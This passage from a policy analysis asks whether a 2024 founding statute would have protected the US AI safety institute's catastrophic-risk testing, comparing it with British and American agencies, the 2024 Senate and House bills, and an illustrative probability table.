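*The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, used similar survival models to study executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and reached a less comforting conclusion. Executive agencies are units inside government departments, usually with no legal existence of their own, so they resemble the AI Security Institute more closely. The paper found that ministers tried to make their mark by ending agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when the media paid attention to the agency.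 Agencies that performed poorly against their targets were not at greater risk, and the replacements performed no better. Agencies that depended less on money voted by Parliament were somewhat safer.

The two results are compatible if distance from ministers is what protects a body. If so, the AI Security Institute lacks that protection, because Labour has not carried out its plan to move it to arm's length. James and colleagues considered new ministers and prime ministers as well as new governments, so their account fits the July 2026 move to the Cabinet Office better than a theory based on party would. But Burnham kept the institute and gave it more money, which a minister would not normally do with a predecessor's project he disliked.

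The Food Standards Agency is a British statutory body that survived but lost some of its work. Parliament legislated for it in 1999 after a series of food scares, and kept it separate from the ministry that promoted farming. According to press reports, the new coalition government considered abolishing it after the 2010 election. Greasley and Hanretty write that the agency instead kept responsibility for food safety, but departments under ministers took over food labelling and checks on whether food was what its sellers claimed. When horse meat later turned up in ready meals labelled as beef, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those changes.

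### Two kinds of drift

Kenneth Shepsle, a political scientist at Harvard, distinguished two ways a policy can move away from the deal its founders made, either of which could cause mission drift. Bureaucratic drift happens when an agency's officials depart from what the legislators who passed the law wanted. Coalitional drift happens when new politicians take office and want something different.

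Shepsle and Murray Horn argued that protecting against one kind of drift tends to make the other worse. If Congress funds an agency one year at a time and lets the president dismiss its head, politicians can quickly correct officials who stray, but the next president can redirect them just as quickly. A fixed term for the director and a separate source of income would make it harder for the next president to redirect the agency, but also harder to correct a director who ignored the law. Other scholars dispute how strict this trade-off is.

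The changes at the American institute came from a change in who held political power. Lutnick wrote a new task list, and the White House later decided who could lead the institute and what it could publish. Nobody has shown that the institute's scientists abandoned their assigned work. Its supporters therefore have more reason to worry about the politicians in charge than about the staff, and a bill that only adds reports and reviews for the staff would address the smaller problem.

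Congress can also cause coalitional drift. It founded the Office of Technology Assessment by statute in 1972 to give members technical advice. Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections, and in 1995 they closed the office by ending its funding, without repealing the law that created it.

### AI bodies under the same change of government

The 2020 Act requires the commerce secretary to establish the National AI Advisory Committee to advise the president on AI. Secretary Raimondo appointed its first members in 2022. There have been no reports of a public meeting since January 2025. The committee exists in law, but it cannot give advice without members and meetings, and the secretary controls the appointments.

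The National AI Research Resource pilot has no founding statute. It gives researchers access to computing power, data and models that they could not afford. The 2020 Act set up a task force to plan such a resource. Biden directed the National Science Foundation to start the pilot in Executive Order 14110, and it launched in January 2024. The CREATE AI Act of 2024 would have written the resource into law, but it did not pass. Trump revoked Biden's order a year after the launch, but the pilot is still running, and Trump supported building on it in his AI Action Plan of July 2025.

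The pilot has no statute, and it has done better than the committee under the same new president. The new administration wanted more computing power for American researchers, and the pilot had some that companies had donated. The administration had less reason to want advice from a committee that its predecessor had appointed. The pilot's better record is therefore not evidence that a statute does harm. The pilot could also rely on the National Science Foundation's general power to support research, much as the US AISI relied on NIST's powers.

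The statute still has some value because a future president who wanted the committee's advice could have the commerce secretary appoint members without asking Congress for a new law. A statute would also let a later government revive a dormant American institute if Congress funded it, although staff with rare skills would be harder to replace than committee members.

South Korea is a more direct comparison because its law covers an AI safety institute. The government opened the institute in November 2024 inside a state-funded research body, and the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act the next month. Under the act, the science minister "may" operate a safety institute, with tasks such as analysing risks and developing evaluation methods, so a minister could close it without breaking the law. The institute survived the change of president when Lee Jae-myung took office in June 2025, but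 the act did not come into force until January 2026. Its survival is therefore not evidence that the act protected it.

### Two British science bodies

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has the strongest protection of any AI-related body in this comparison. Boris Johnson's Conservative government designed it to fund ambitious research that might fail, and Parliament passed its founding act in February 2022. Ministers can dissolve it through regulations, but not until ten years after the act became law. Closing it sooner would require another act. Labour kept ARIA after winning the 2024 election and increased its funding the next year.

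The act protects ARIA's existence but doesn't fix which subjects it works on. One of its programmes, Safeguarded AI, researches ways to give mathematical guarantees about how an AI system will behave. ARIA could end that programme without breaking the act, and its independence would make it hard for a minister to order or prevent this.

The government said it intended to give the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation a statute, as it later did with the AI Security Institute. Theresa May's government set up the centre in 2018 as an advisory body inside a department, but no statute followed. The centre published a long review of bias in algorithms in 2020 and had a board of outside experts until 2023. In February 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a team of civil servants that helps organisations use AI responsibly. The unit continued the centre's practical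 work, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which Kyle later cited when he took bias out of the AI Security Institute's remit, but it no longer provided independent advice.

All of this happened under Conservative governments, so a hostile successor government was not to blame. A statute requiring an independent board would have made the change harder, but one that only established the centre would still have let ministers staff it entirely with civil servants.

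The table sorts the cases by whether the body had a statute and whether its work continued. The American institute appears twice because some of its functions fared better than others.

| | Work continued | Work lapsed or moved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | ARIA; South Korea's AI safety institute (act in force only since January 2026) | National AI Advisory Committee (no public meetings reported); Food Standards Agency's work on labelling and authenticity |
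| No founding statute | National AI Research Resource pilot; the British institute's work on cyber risk and loss of control; the American institute's cyber testing | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's independent advice; the American institute's work with civil society and on labelling AI-made content |

These cases are too few to show how often a statute protects a function, but they do show that work can continue without a statute and stop despite one. In most of them, the wishes of the government in office explain the result better than the legal basis does. ARIA is not a clear exception, because Labour liked it too, so its statutory protection has not yet been tested against a government that wanted it closed.

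### How a statutory duty can go unperformed

A government that dislikes a statutory duty can undermine it without repealing it, by withholding money, dismissing staff, or leaving the body without leaders. The Trump administration has done all three since January 2025, and the lawsuits that followed give a better idea of how much a statute would protect the American institute.

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president hold back appropriated money for 45 days while Congress considers a request to cancel it. If Congress doesn't agree, the president must release the money. In late August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel about $4.9 billion in foreign aid that would expire when the fiscal year ended on 30 September, before the 45 days were up. Aid groups sued, and on 26 September the Supreme Court allowed him to withhold about $4 billion while the case continued, because the majority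 thought the 1974 act probably prevented private groups from bringing this kind of suit.

The act does allow the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office, to sue, but none has ever won a judgment under it. Congress can therefore fund an institute by law and still have trouble making a president spend the money. Congress would be in a weaker position with the American institute than with foreign aid, because the institute's $10 million appears only in an explanatory statement, which is not law.

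The US Agency for International Development (USAID) would have spent much of the disputed aid, and its history is a warning to anyone who wants to write the institute into law. Kennedy set up USAID by executive action in 1961, and Congress wrote it into law in 1998. In early 2025 the administration cancelled most of its programmes and removed most of its staff, and on 1 July the State Department took over what was left, although Congress had not repealed the 1998 law. The statute may have helped USAID survive several changes of president, but it did not save the agency when one president was determined to end it and the majority in Congress did not stop him.

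Staff cuts can have the same effect even if the money is available. In March 2025 the Education Department announced that it would cut its workforce by about half. Its National Center for Education Statistics went from about 100 employees to three. A 2002 law requires the center to send the president and Congress a report on the condition of education by 1 June each year, the kind of precise duty that an AI institute's supporters might want. In 2025 the center missed the deadline for the full report and first published only a short set of highlights. That July the Supreme Court, without giving reasons, let the layoffs proceed while a lawsuit by several states continued.

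A precise duty can still help in court. In spring 2025 the health department made deep cuts to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which by law must offer coal miners screening for black lung disease. A miner sued, and in May a federal judge in West Virginia ordered the department to restore the screening programme. The miner had a right to a particular service and could show that he had lost it. If the American institute stopped testing models for biological risk, it is hard to think of anyone who would be in that position. Developers would have little reason to complain, and members of the public could not easily show that a missing test had harmed them.

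A government can also leave a body unable to act by removing its leaders. On 27 January 2025 Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox, a member of the National Labor Relations Board, although her term had more than three years left and the law allowed removal only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. The board needs three members to decide cases, and her dismissal left it with two. Its legal duties had not changed, but apart from short periods when courts reinstated her, it could not decide cases until the Senate confirmed new members that December.

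The Supreme Court had accepted this kind of protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. In 2020 it refused to extend the protection to an agency with a single head. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the commission, in March 2025, and *Trump v. Slaughter* brought the 1935 decision itself before the justices. In September they voted six to three to let him keep her out of office while they considered the case. At the argument that December, most of them seemed inclined to side with the president.

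Unlike commissioners, the director of the American institute is several levels below the president. Courts have been more willing to let Congress protect subordinate officials with limited duties, so a law could probably give the director a fixed term and require a good reason for dismissal. That might have made it harder to force Collins Burns out after four days in April 2026. It would not have helped after Chris Fall resigned in July, because a fixed term doesn't require anyone to fill a vacancy. Congress would also need to set a deadline for appointing a successor, and even then a commerce secretary could choose someone with no interest in the catastrophic-risk work.

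## Would a law passed in 2024 have protected the catastrophic-risk work?

Statutes have protected some federal programmes from a hostile administration and failed to protect others, so the general record can't show what a law would have done for the American institute. The answer depends on the two bills that Congress considered in 2024 and on the officials who would have carried them out. The claim that such a law would have protected the catastrophic-risk functions needs five premises:

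1. The institutes had no founding statute.
2. The lack of one made the later changes easier.
3. Congress could have passed a bill in 2024.
4. That bill would have made the catastrophic-risk work a legal duty.
5. An administration that did not want the work would have carried out the duty anyway.

Premises 1 and 2 make up the exposure claim. The protection claim requires premises 3 to 5 to all be true, because even a well-drafted law would not have protected the work if it could not pass.

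### The missing statute

The American institute did have some law behind it, including NIST's duties under the 2020 Act and the money Congress voted each year. But none of that law requires a weapons test or research on loss of control. Premise 1 therefore still holds in the sense that matters here, and it holds without qualification in Britain.

Premise 2 is also true, but it explains less than it seems to, because nobody who could have stopped Lutnick in June 2025 wanted to. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, and Obernolte, one of the institute's most active supporters, thought its functions had hardly changed. If a 2024 law had required Lutnick to seek an amendment, Congress might have passed one.

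Still, he would have needed at least seven Democratic senators, who could have asked for something in return. Officials also make many decisions they would never take to Congress. The White House would not have sought an act of Congress to pause CAISI's publication of its model assessments for six weeks. A statute is most useful against small decisions like that one, if it covers them.

### A bill in 2024

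The obvious objection to premise 3 is that Congress tried to pass a bill and failed. Cantwell's committee ordered the Senate bill, S. 4178, reported in July, according to LegiScan's *US SB4178* (2024), but the bill reached the Senate's calendar of measures ready for debate only in December, when a separate vote was almost impossible.

The defence bill was a realistic alternative route for an institute statute. Negotiators put the NSA's AI Security Center into it, both committees had approved their institute bills by voice vote, and the largest developers supported those bills. A slightly different bargain between party leaders might have been enough. A 2024 law is therefore plausible, but only one that Republican negotiators would have accepted after Trump's victory.

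That condition weakens premise 4. The House bill, H.R. 9497, was easier to accept and imposed the fewest duties. Adding weapons tests from the Senate bill would have improved the law but could have lost it votes. The two premises are therefore in tension, and an argument that assumes both the Senate bill's duties and the House bill's chances of passing is too optimistic.

### What the bills would have stopped

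If Biden had signed the Senate bill on 23 December 2024, the day he signed that year's defence bill, NIST would have had until 23 March 2025 to establish the institute, until 21 June to set up its consortium, and until 23 December to start the testbed programme with the Energy Department. All three deadlines would have fallen after Trump took office, so his appointees would have been responsible for meeting them.

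The House bill set no date for opening its center (Future of Life Institute, *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table*, 2024). But it would have required NIST to report on the center's budget, goals and priorities each year, within 90 days of the president's budget request. The first report would have been due in the summer of 2025, within about three months of Lutnick's new task list.

The table shows how the Senate bill, as approved in committee, and the House bill, as introduced, would have affected five events. "Forbidden" means officials would have broken the law, and "hindered" means they would have met an obstacle they could get around.

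| Event | Senate bill (S. 4178) | House bill (H.R. 9497) |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick renames the US AISI, June 2025 | Forbidden as a legal name; a second public name still possible | The same, but the law itself would have dropped "safety" |
| Lutnick narrows the mandate, June 2025 | Forbidden to drop labelling or work with foreign counterparts; untouched on loss of control | Hindered by a duty to support research on risks "across several timescales" |
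| The White House removes the director, April 2026 | Untouched | Untouched |
| The White House halts model assessments, June 2026 | Untouched | Hindered by a route for complaints about scientific integrity |
| Staff report informally to the White House, autumn 2026 | Hindered by limits on sharing companies' confidential material | Untouched |

#### The name and the mandate

Either bill would have set the institute's name in law, and Trump's order on "Super Intelligence" would not have changed that name, because the order covers only non-statutory documents. But a legal name would have done little to protect the catastrophic-risk work, and officials could still have used another name in public, as the Defense Department does.

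The Senate bill would have made it harder for Lutnick to change the institute's tasks. Its seven functions included tools for labelling AI-made content and coordination with foreign counterparts, both of which he dropped. He could still have added assessments of rival countries' models, because the bill's functions "include" those seven but are not limited to them. He could also have left out loss of control, which the bill never mentions.

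The House bill would have required him to support some research on longer-term risks, so he could not have told the center to work only on "demonstrable" ones, but a few grants would have met that requirement. Both bills required a consortium that included civil society, but neither required the institute to follow its advice.

#### The director

The Senate bill's first draft included a director who would "report directly" to the head of NIST, but the sponsors dropped the post. The text that Congress printed in December still mentions it once, in a clause that bars the "Director of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" from spending the Energy Department's money. The Future of Life Institute warned that leaving out a leader could hinder decisions, especially in the first year.

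The House bill made the head of NIST the center's director, or let that official name someone else. Under that bill, Collin Burns would have been the NIST head's appointee, and the NIST head could have legally replaced him after four days. In July 2026, Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, took over the center as a second job, which was the House bill's default arrangement.

#### The halt to publication

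The Senate bill would have required the institute to publish tools and guidance that help companies protect AI systems from attack. It would have let NIST's director release information in aggregated form, but would not have required the institute to publish its assessments of models. Since late July 2026 the institute has published guidance but few test results, which would come close to satisfying the bill.

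The House bill's scientific integrity clause could have given CAISI's staff a way to complain anonymously. It relied on section 1009 of the America COMPETES Act, a 2007 law that already covers scientists at civilian agencies such as NIST. That law was in force in June 2026 and did not prevent the halt. Officials could also say they were protecting national security rather than distorting a finding.

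#### The reporting line

Both bills placed the institute under NIST, so moving it formally into the White House would have needed an amendment. But the Associated Press described an informal arrangement, and neither bill covered informal reporting lines.

The Senate bill's secrecy clause might have mattered more, because it would have barred staff from passing a developer's confidential documents to a White House office, though they could perhaps still have described their own test results. The national security exception that Tsalidis and Klein wanted could have removed the bill's only real obstacle to the White House arrangement.

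#### The weapons tests

None of the five events directly involved the Senate's testbed programme, the only part of either bill that named chemical and biological weapons. Its duty to prioritise these threats is the best evidence for premise 4. But the programme's secrecy clause allows only the company and "the Institute", which in that section means NIST, to see confidential material. Read literally, it would have kept the Energy Department's laboratories from seeing the confidential details of models they were supposed to help test. Lawyers might have found a way round this, but an unwilling official could have used it as a reason for delay.

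So premise 4 is partly true of the Senate bill and, apart from a general duty to support research on risks, false of the House bill. Neither bill would have required anyone to test a model for loss of control. Even vague duties would probably help, because staff can cite them in arguments with superiors and friendly members of Congress can build on them later. But that is an advantage in future negotiations, and premise 4 requires a duty.

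### An unwilling administration

The cancelled foreign aid and the missed education report show that the current administration will ignore some duties set by statute. Anyone who defends premise 5 has to explain why it would have been more likely to carry out a duty to test AI.

The administration never treated the American institute as it treated USAID. Kratsios wants Congress to codify the institute, and cyber testing continued although no law required it. Officials objected to particular parts of the work, especially the independent publication of results, and to a director from Anthropic. Given these views, the administration would probably have met a 2024 law's requirements with minimal work. It could have kept the cyber tests, funded a study on longer-term risks and let the biological tests wait for an agreement between NIST and the Energy Department.

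Enforcement would have depended mostly on Congress, where the president's party would have chaired the committees for the first two years after the law passed. Democrats will take over the committees in January 2027, and Lau and colleagues quote Senator Ed Markey joking that they will need "to plant new forests" for their subpoenas. A new chair could ask why NIST had missed a report or never opened a testbed. That oversight is an advantage of a statute, but it would have come after all the events in the table.

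Members of Congress can ask questions without a statute, as they did in August about the missing assessments, but officials can now answer that no law obliges them to publish anything.

### How the chances combine

The law protects the work only if the last three premises all hold, though each may look reasonable alone. The percentages below are invented for illustration. Each is the chance that a premise holds if those above it in the table are true, so multiplying them gives the chance that all three hold.

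| Premise | Sceptical reader | Middle view | Hopeful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress passes a bill in 2024 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| The bill makes the catastrophic-risk work a duty | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| The administration carries out the duty | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| All three | About 1% | 5% | About 25% |

Even the hopeful reader, who thinks that both passage and compliance were likely, ends up with a chance of only one in four.

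In the middle view, making passage certain raises the result from 5 to 12.5 percent, making compliance certain raises it to 10 percent, and making the duty certain raises it to 20 percent. The duty matters most because it has the lowest probability of the three, as it does for the other two readers. Its low figure is also much better supported than any figure for passage or compliance, because it rests on the text of the bills. A campaigner in 2024 would have gained more by getting three kinds of test listed under "shall" than by finding a few more votes for the bills as they stood, unless adding the list lost those votes.

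This calculation treats protection as all or nothing, so its result is too low for some kinds of benefit. Even a weak law might have kept the institute open and helped it recruit. The calculation also counts cases in which the work would have continued without a law. Cyber testing did continue, so a statute would have added nothing to it so far. If a particular kind of test had an even chance of stopping without a law, excluding the cases in which it would have continued anyway would reduce the middle reader's 5 percent to about 2.5 percent.

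### Other causes of the change

A statute would also have helped little if something else caused most of the changes. The main other possible causes are new political priorities, small budgets, dependence on developers' consent, and hostility to particular companies. The British institute is a useful test because it had no statute either.

Political priorities explain the most. A Labour government and a Republican one dropped "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other. The institutes later diverged as their leaders did. Burnham asked the UK institute to publish a warning about loss of control, while the White House stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

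"Priorities" can explain almost anything in hindsight, so the theory needs testing against a case that could contradict it. One such case is February 2026, when Narayan spoke in favour of discussing present harms but the institute showed no sign of cutting its work on loss of control. A minister's views evidently do not change every researcher's work, at least not quickly. Staff and money sustained the British work through that period, and a statute might do something similar.

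The American institute's appropriation stayed at $10 million, so budgets can't explain the 2025 changes in Washington, but they do help explain what happened to the work afterwards. Both institutes took on new tasks that year, and only the British one got much more money to pay for them. The American staff probably had to choose between subjects, which may be one reason why the biological testing in their published reports is so limited.

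Both institutes depend on developers' consent, so that dependence can't explain the difference between them. It does limit what a law passed in 2024 could have protected, because neither bill would have obliged a company to hand over a model. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 also kept access voluntary. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order rules out compulsory licensing and provides for a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. If developers stopped cooperating, staff with a legal duty to test could still test only open-weight models and whatever the public can use.

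In November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the NSA access to their models before release. The agency would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to check whether the models could help with serious cyber-attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to adopt its recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Catastrophic-risk testing could therefore become a legal duty without the American institute gaining anything, because the bill gives the reviews to the NSA.

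Hostility to particular companies explains the removal of Burns well, and perhaps part of Commerce's decision to restrict Anthropic's models two months later. It doesn't explain the renaming or the new task list of 2025. In Britain, ministers announced an agreement with Anthropic on the day they renamed their institute. A statute might not have helped against such hostility, since suspicion of industry staff was already strong enough in 2024 that Ted Cruz's amendment to the Senate bill required yearly audits of temporary fellows, consultants and contractors.

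The lack of a statute is still part of the explanation. It let officials act quickly and without seeking approval, but it gave them no reason to act. British ministers had at least as much freedom and used much of it to expand the work.

The comparison is limited because the British institute has never faced a government that disliked its work. Its case shows that catastrophic-risk work can grow without a statute under friendly ministers, but not what a hostile minister would do. The American case is also an incomplete test, because the administration has been friendly to some of the work while being hostile to some of the people involved.

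### If the institutes exchanged budgets and legal forms

If the US and UK institutes swapped legal forms, very little would change. The British institute would become an office inside a measurement agency that has general powers over AI standards, and ministers would have to give a committee 30 days' notice before some kinds of reorganisation. The American institute would become a team of civil servants with no legal existence apart from its department. The American form has slightly more law behind it, yet the British institute has kept more of its catastrophic-risk work, as far as outsiders can tell.

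Swapping the two institutes' budgets would matter much more. The Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, which implies around $80 million for Britain. Transformer puts the British budget at "almost six times" the American one, but it counts $15 million for the American institute this year because it includes half of a $10 million loan. That implies just under $90 million for Britain, so the two estimates nearly agree.

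If the British institute had only the American appropriation of $10 million, or about £7.5 million, it could not keep its present staff. That is £75,000 for each of a hundred technical experts, before any spending on computing power, offices or research grants. Ministers might still want tests for biological weapons and loss of control, but they would have to choose between subjects or borrow people from other agencies.

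With $80 million or $90 million, the American institute could have hired specialists in biology and loss of control without taking money from cyber testing. It could also have built better tools, which might have encouraged developers to cooperate. But the White House could still have removed Burns, stopped the assessments and asked the staff to report to it. A larger institute might also have attracted more political attention.

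So swapping the two institutes' budgets would have changed how much work the staff could do, but swapping their existing legal forms would have changed almost nothing. Swapping governments would matter most for control of the work. If the officials who answered Burnham's request for a public warning had worked for Trump's White House, there is little reason to think that their institute's legal form would have got the warning published.

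A real founding statute would go further than either institute's present legal form. The experiment shows only that the existing legal differences between the institutes can't explain why they fared differently, so such a law could still have helped.

### Who expects a statute to help

Obernolte argues for stability. According to MeriTalk, his plan to codify CAISI builds on the recommendations of a bipartisan House task force that he co-led, and he called its evaluations "essential in creating a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators". That description fits poorly with his 2024 bill, which would have stopped regulators from using what a company shared with the center to regulate that company. Regulators could have used the center's methods, but not its evidence about a particular developer's model.

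Transformer goes further and writes that codifying CAISI would "help insulate it from political influence". This is the article's own claim, not a quote from Charlie Bullock, the Institute for Law & AI lawyer it interviews. Bullock says more modestly that under Obernolte's 2026 bill the centre could do something similar to its present work, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". He also expects interest in a stronger institute to come in bursts, after frightening events. Both remarks fit the event test better than the claim of insulation does. The 2024 bills would have made the institute harder to close, but they did not address most kinds of political influence.

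Companies and trade associations tend to talk about resources. In *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a collection of endorsements from Senator Todd Young's office, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association complains that the British institute has ten times the staff and funding of CAISI. He presents Young and Cantwell's new bill as a remedy, but it authorizes no money for CAISI. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for the US institute. The companies have a point about budgets, but the institute could get a larger appropriation without a founding statute, and a statute would not guarantee more money.

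Austin Carson, the founder of SeedAI, says in the same collection of endorsements that the new partnerships between government, industry and researchers "will compound over decades". This is a better argument for a statute than Lekas's, because researchers and developers may invest more in a working relationship with an office that they expect to exist in ten years. That benefit would be hard to measure, and it would help recruitment and cooperation more than it would help any particular test.

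Cruz took the opposite side in 2024, when he objected to writing Biden's directions to NIST into law. His objection came close to a general argument against entrenching one administration's policy, though he never made one. It has some force whichever party is in power. A president who wins an election on a promise to change AI policy ought to be able to change it, and it is odd to protect a small research office from voters.

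The same objection now applies to Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, which would make Lutnick's comparisons with foreign rivals a legal duty for five years. Republicans who accepted Cruz's argument in 2024 would have to explain why it no longer holds, and Democrats who rejected it may find it more attractive. Both could avoid this problem by agreeing on tests that either party would want, such as tests for biological weapons. Requiring these tests would entrench much less policy than a duty to secure American dominance or to promote a particular idea of fairness.

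No prominent figure argues for leaving the institute flexible. The closest argument, which the Associated Press reports without naming anyone, is that moving closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, instead wants "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy. Officials can quickly give a body influence through an informal arrangement, but they can withdraw it just as quickly.

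A more general argument for flexibility is that AI changes faster than Congress legislates. Neither of the 2024 bills, for example, mentions an agent that escapes its operators' control, which by October 2026 was the subject of the institute's main guidance. A strict list from 2024 could have kept staff busy with older dangers and left no money for new ones. Officials free to choose their own priorities could respond in weeks, as the British institute did when it built tests of whether an AI agent could copy itself.

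Bullock's employer, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), promotes a related idea that it calls "radical optionality", meaning research and policy that keep choices open while the future of AI is uncertain. AI Frontiers' *Charlie Bullock* describes his July 2026 essay on the subject as a case for preparing governments now to deal competently with advanced AI later. The idea is compatible with a statute, since a law that guaranteed the institute's staff and budget could serve that purpose well.

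Congress can also write flexibility into a duty. After its list of weapons threats, the Senate's testbed section added "such other capabilities" as either of the two officials in charge decided were necessary. Either could have added tests for loss of control without a new law, but both would still have had to give priority to the listed weapons. This kind of list answers most of the argument for flexibility, but in 2024 Congress attached it to a programme with no dedicated money and two officials in charge.
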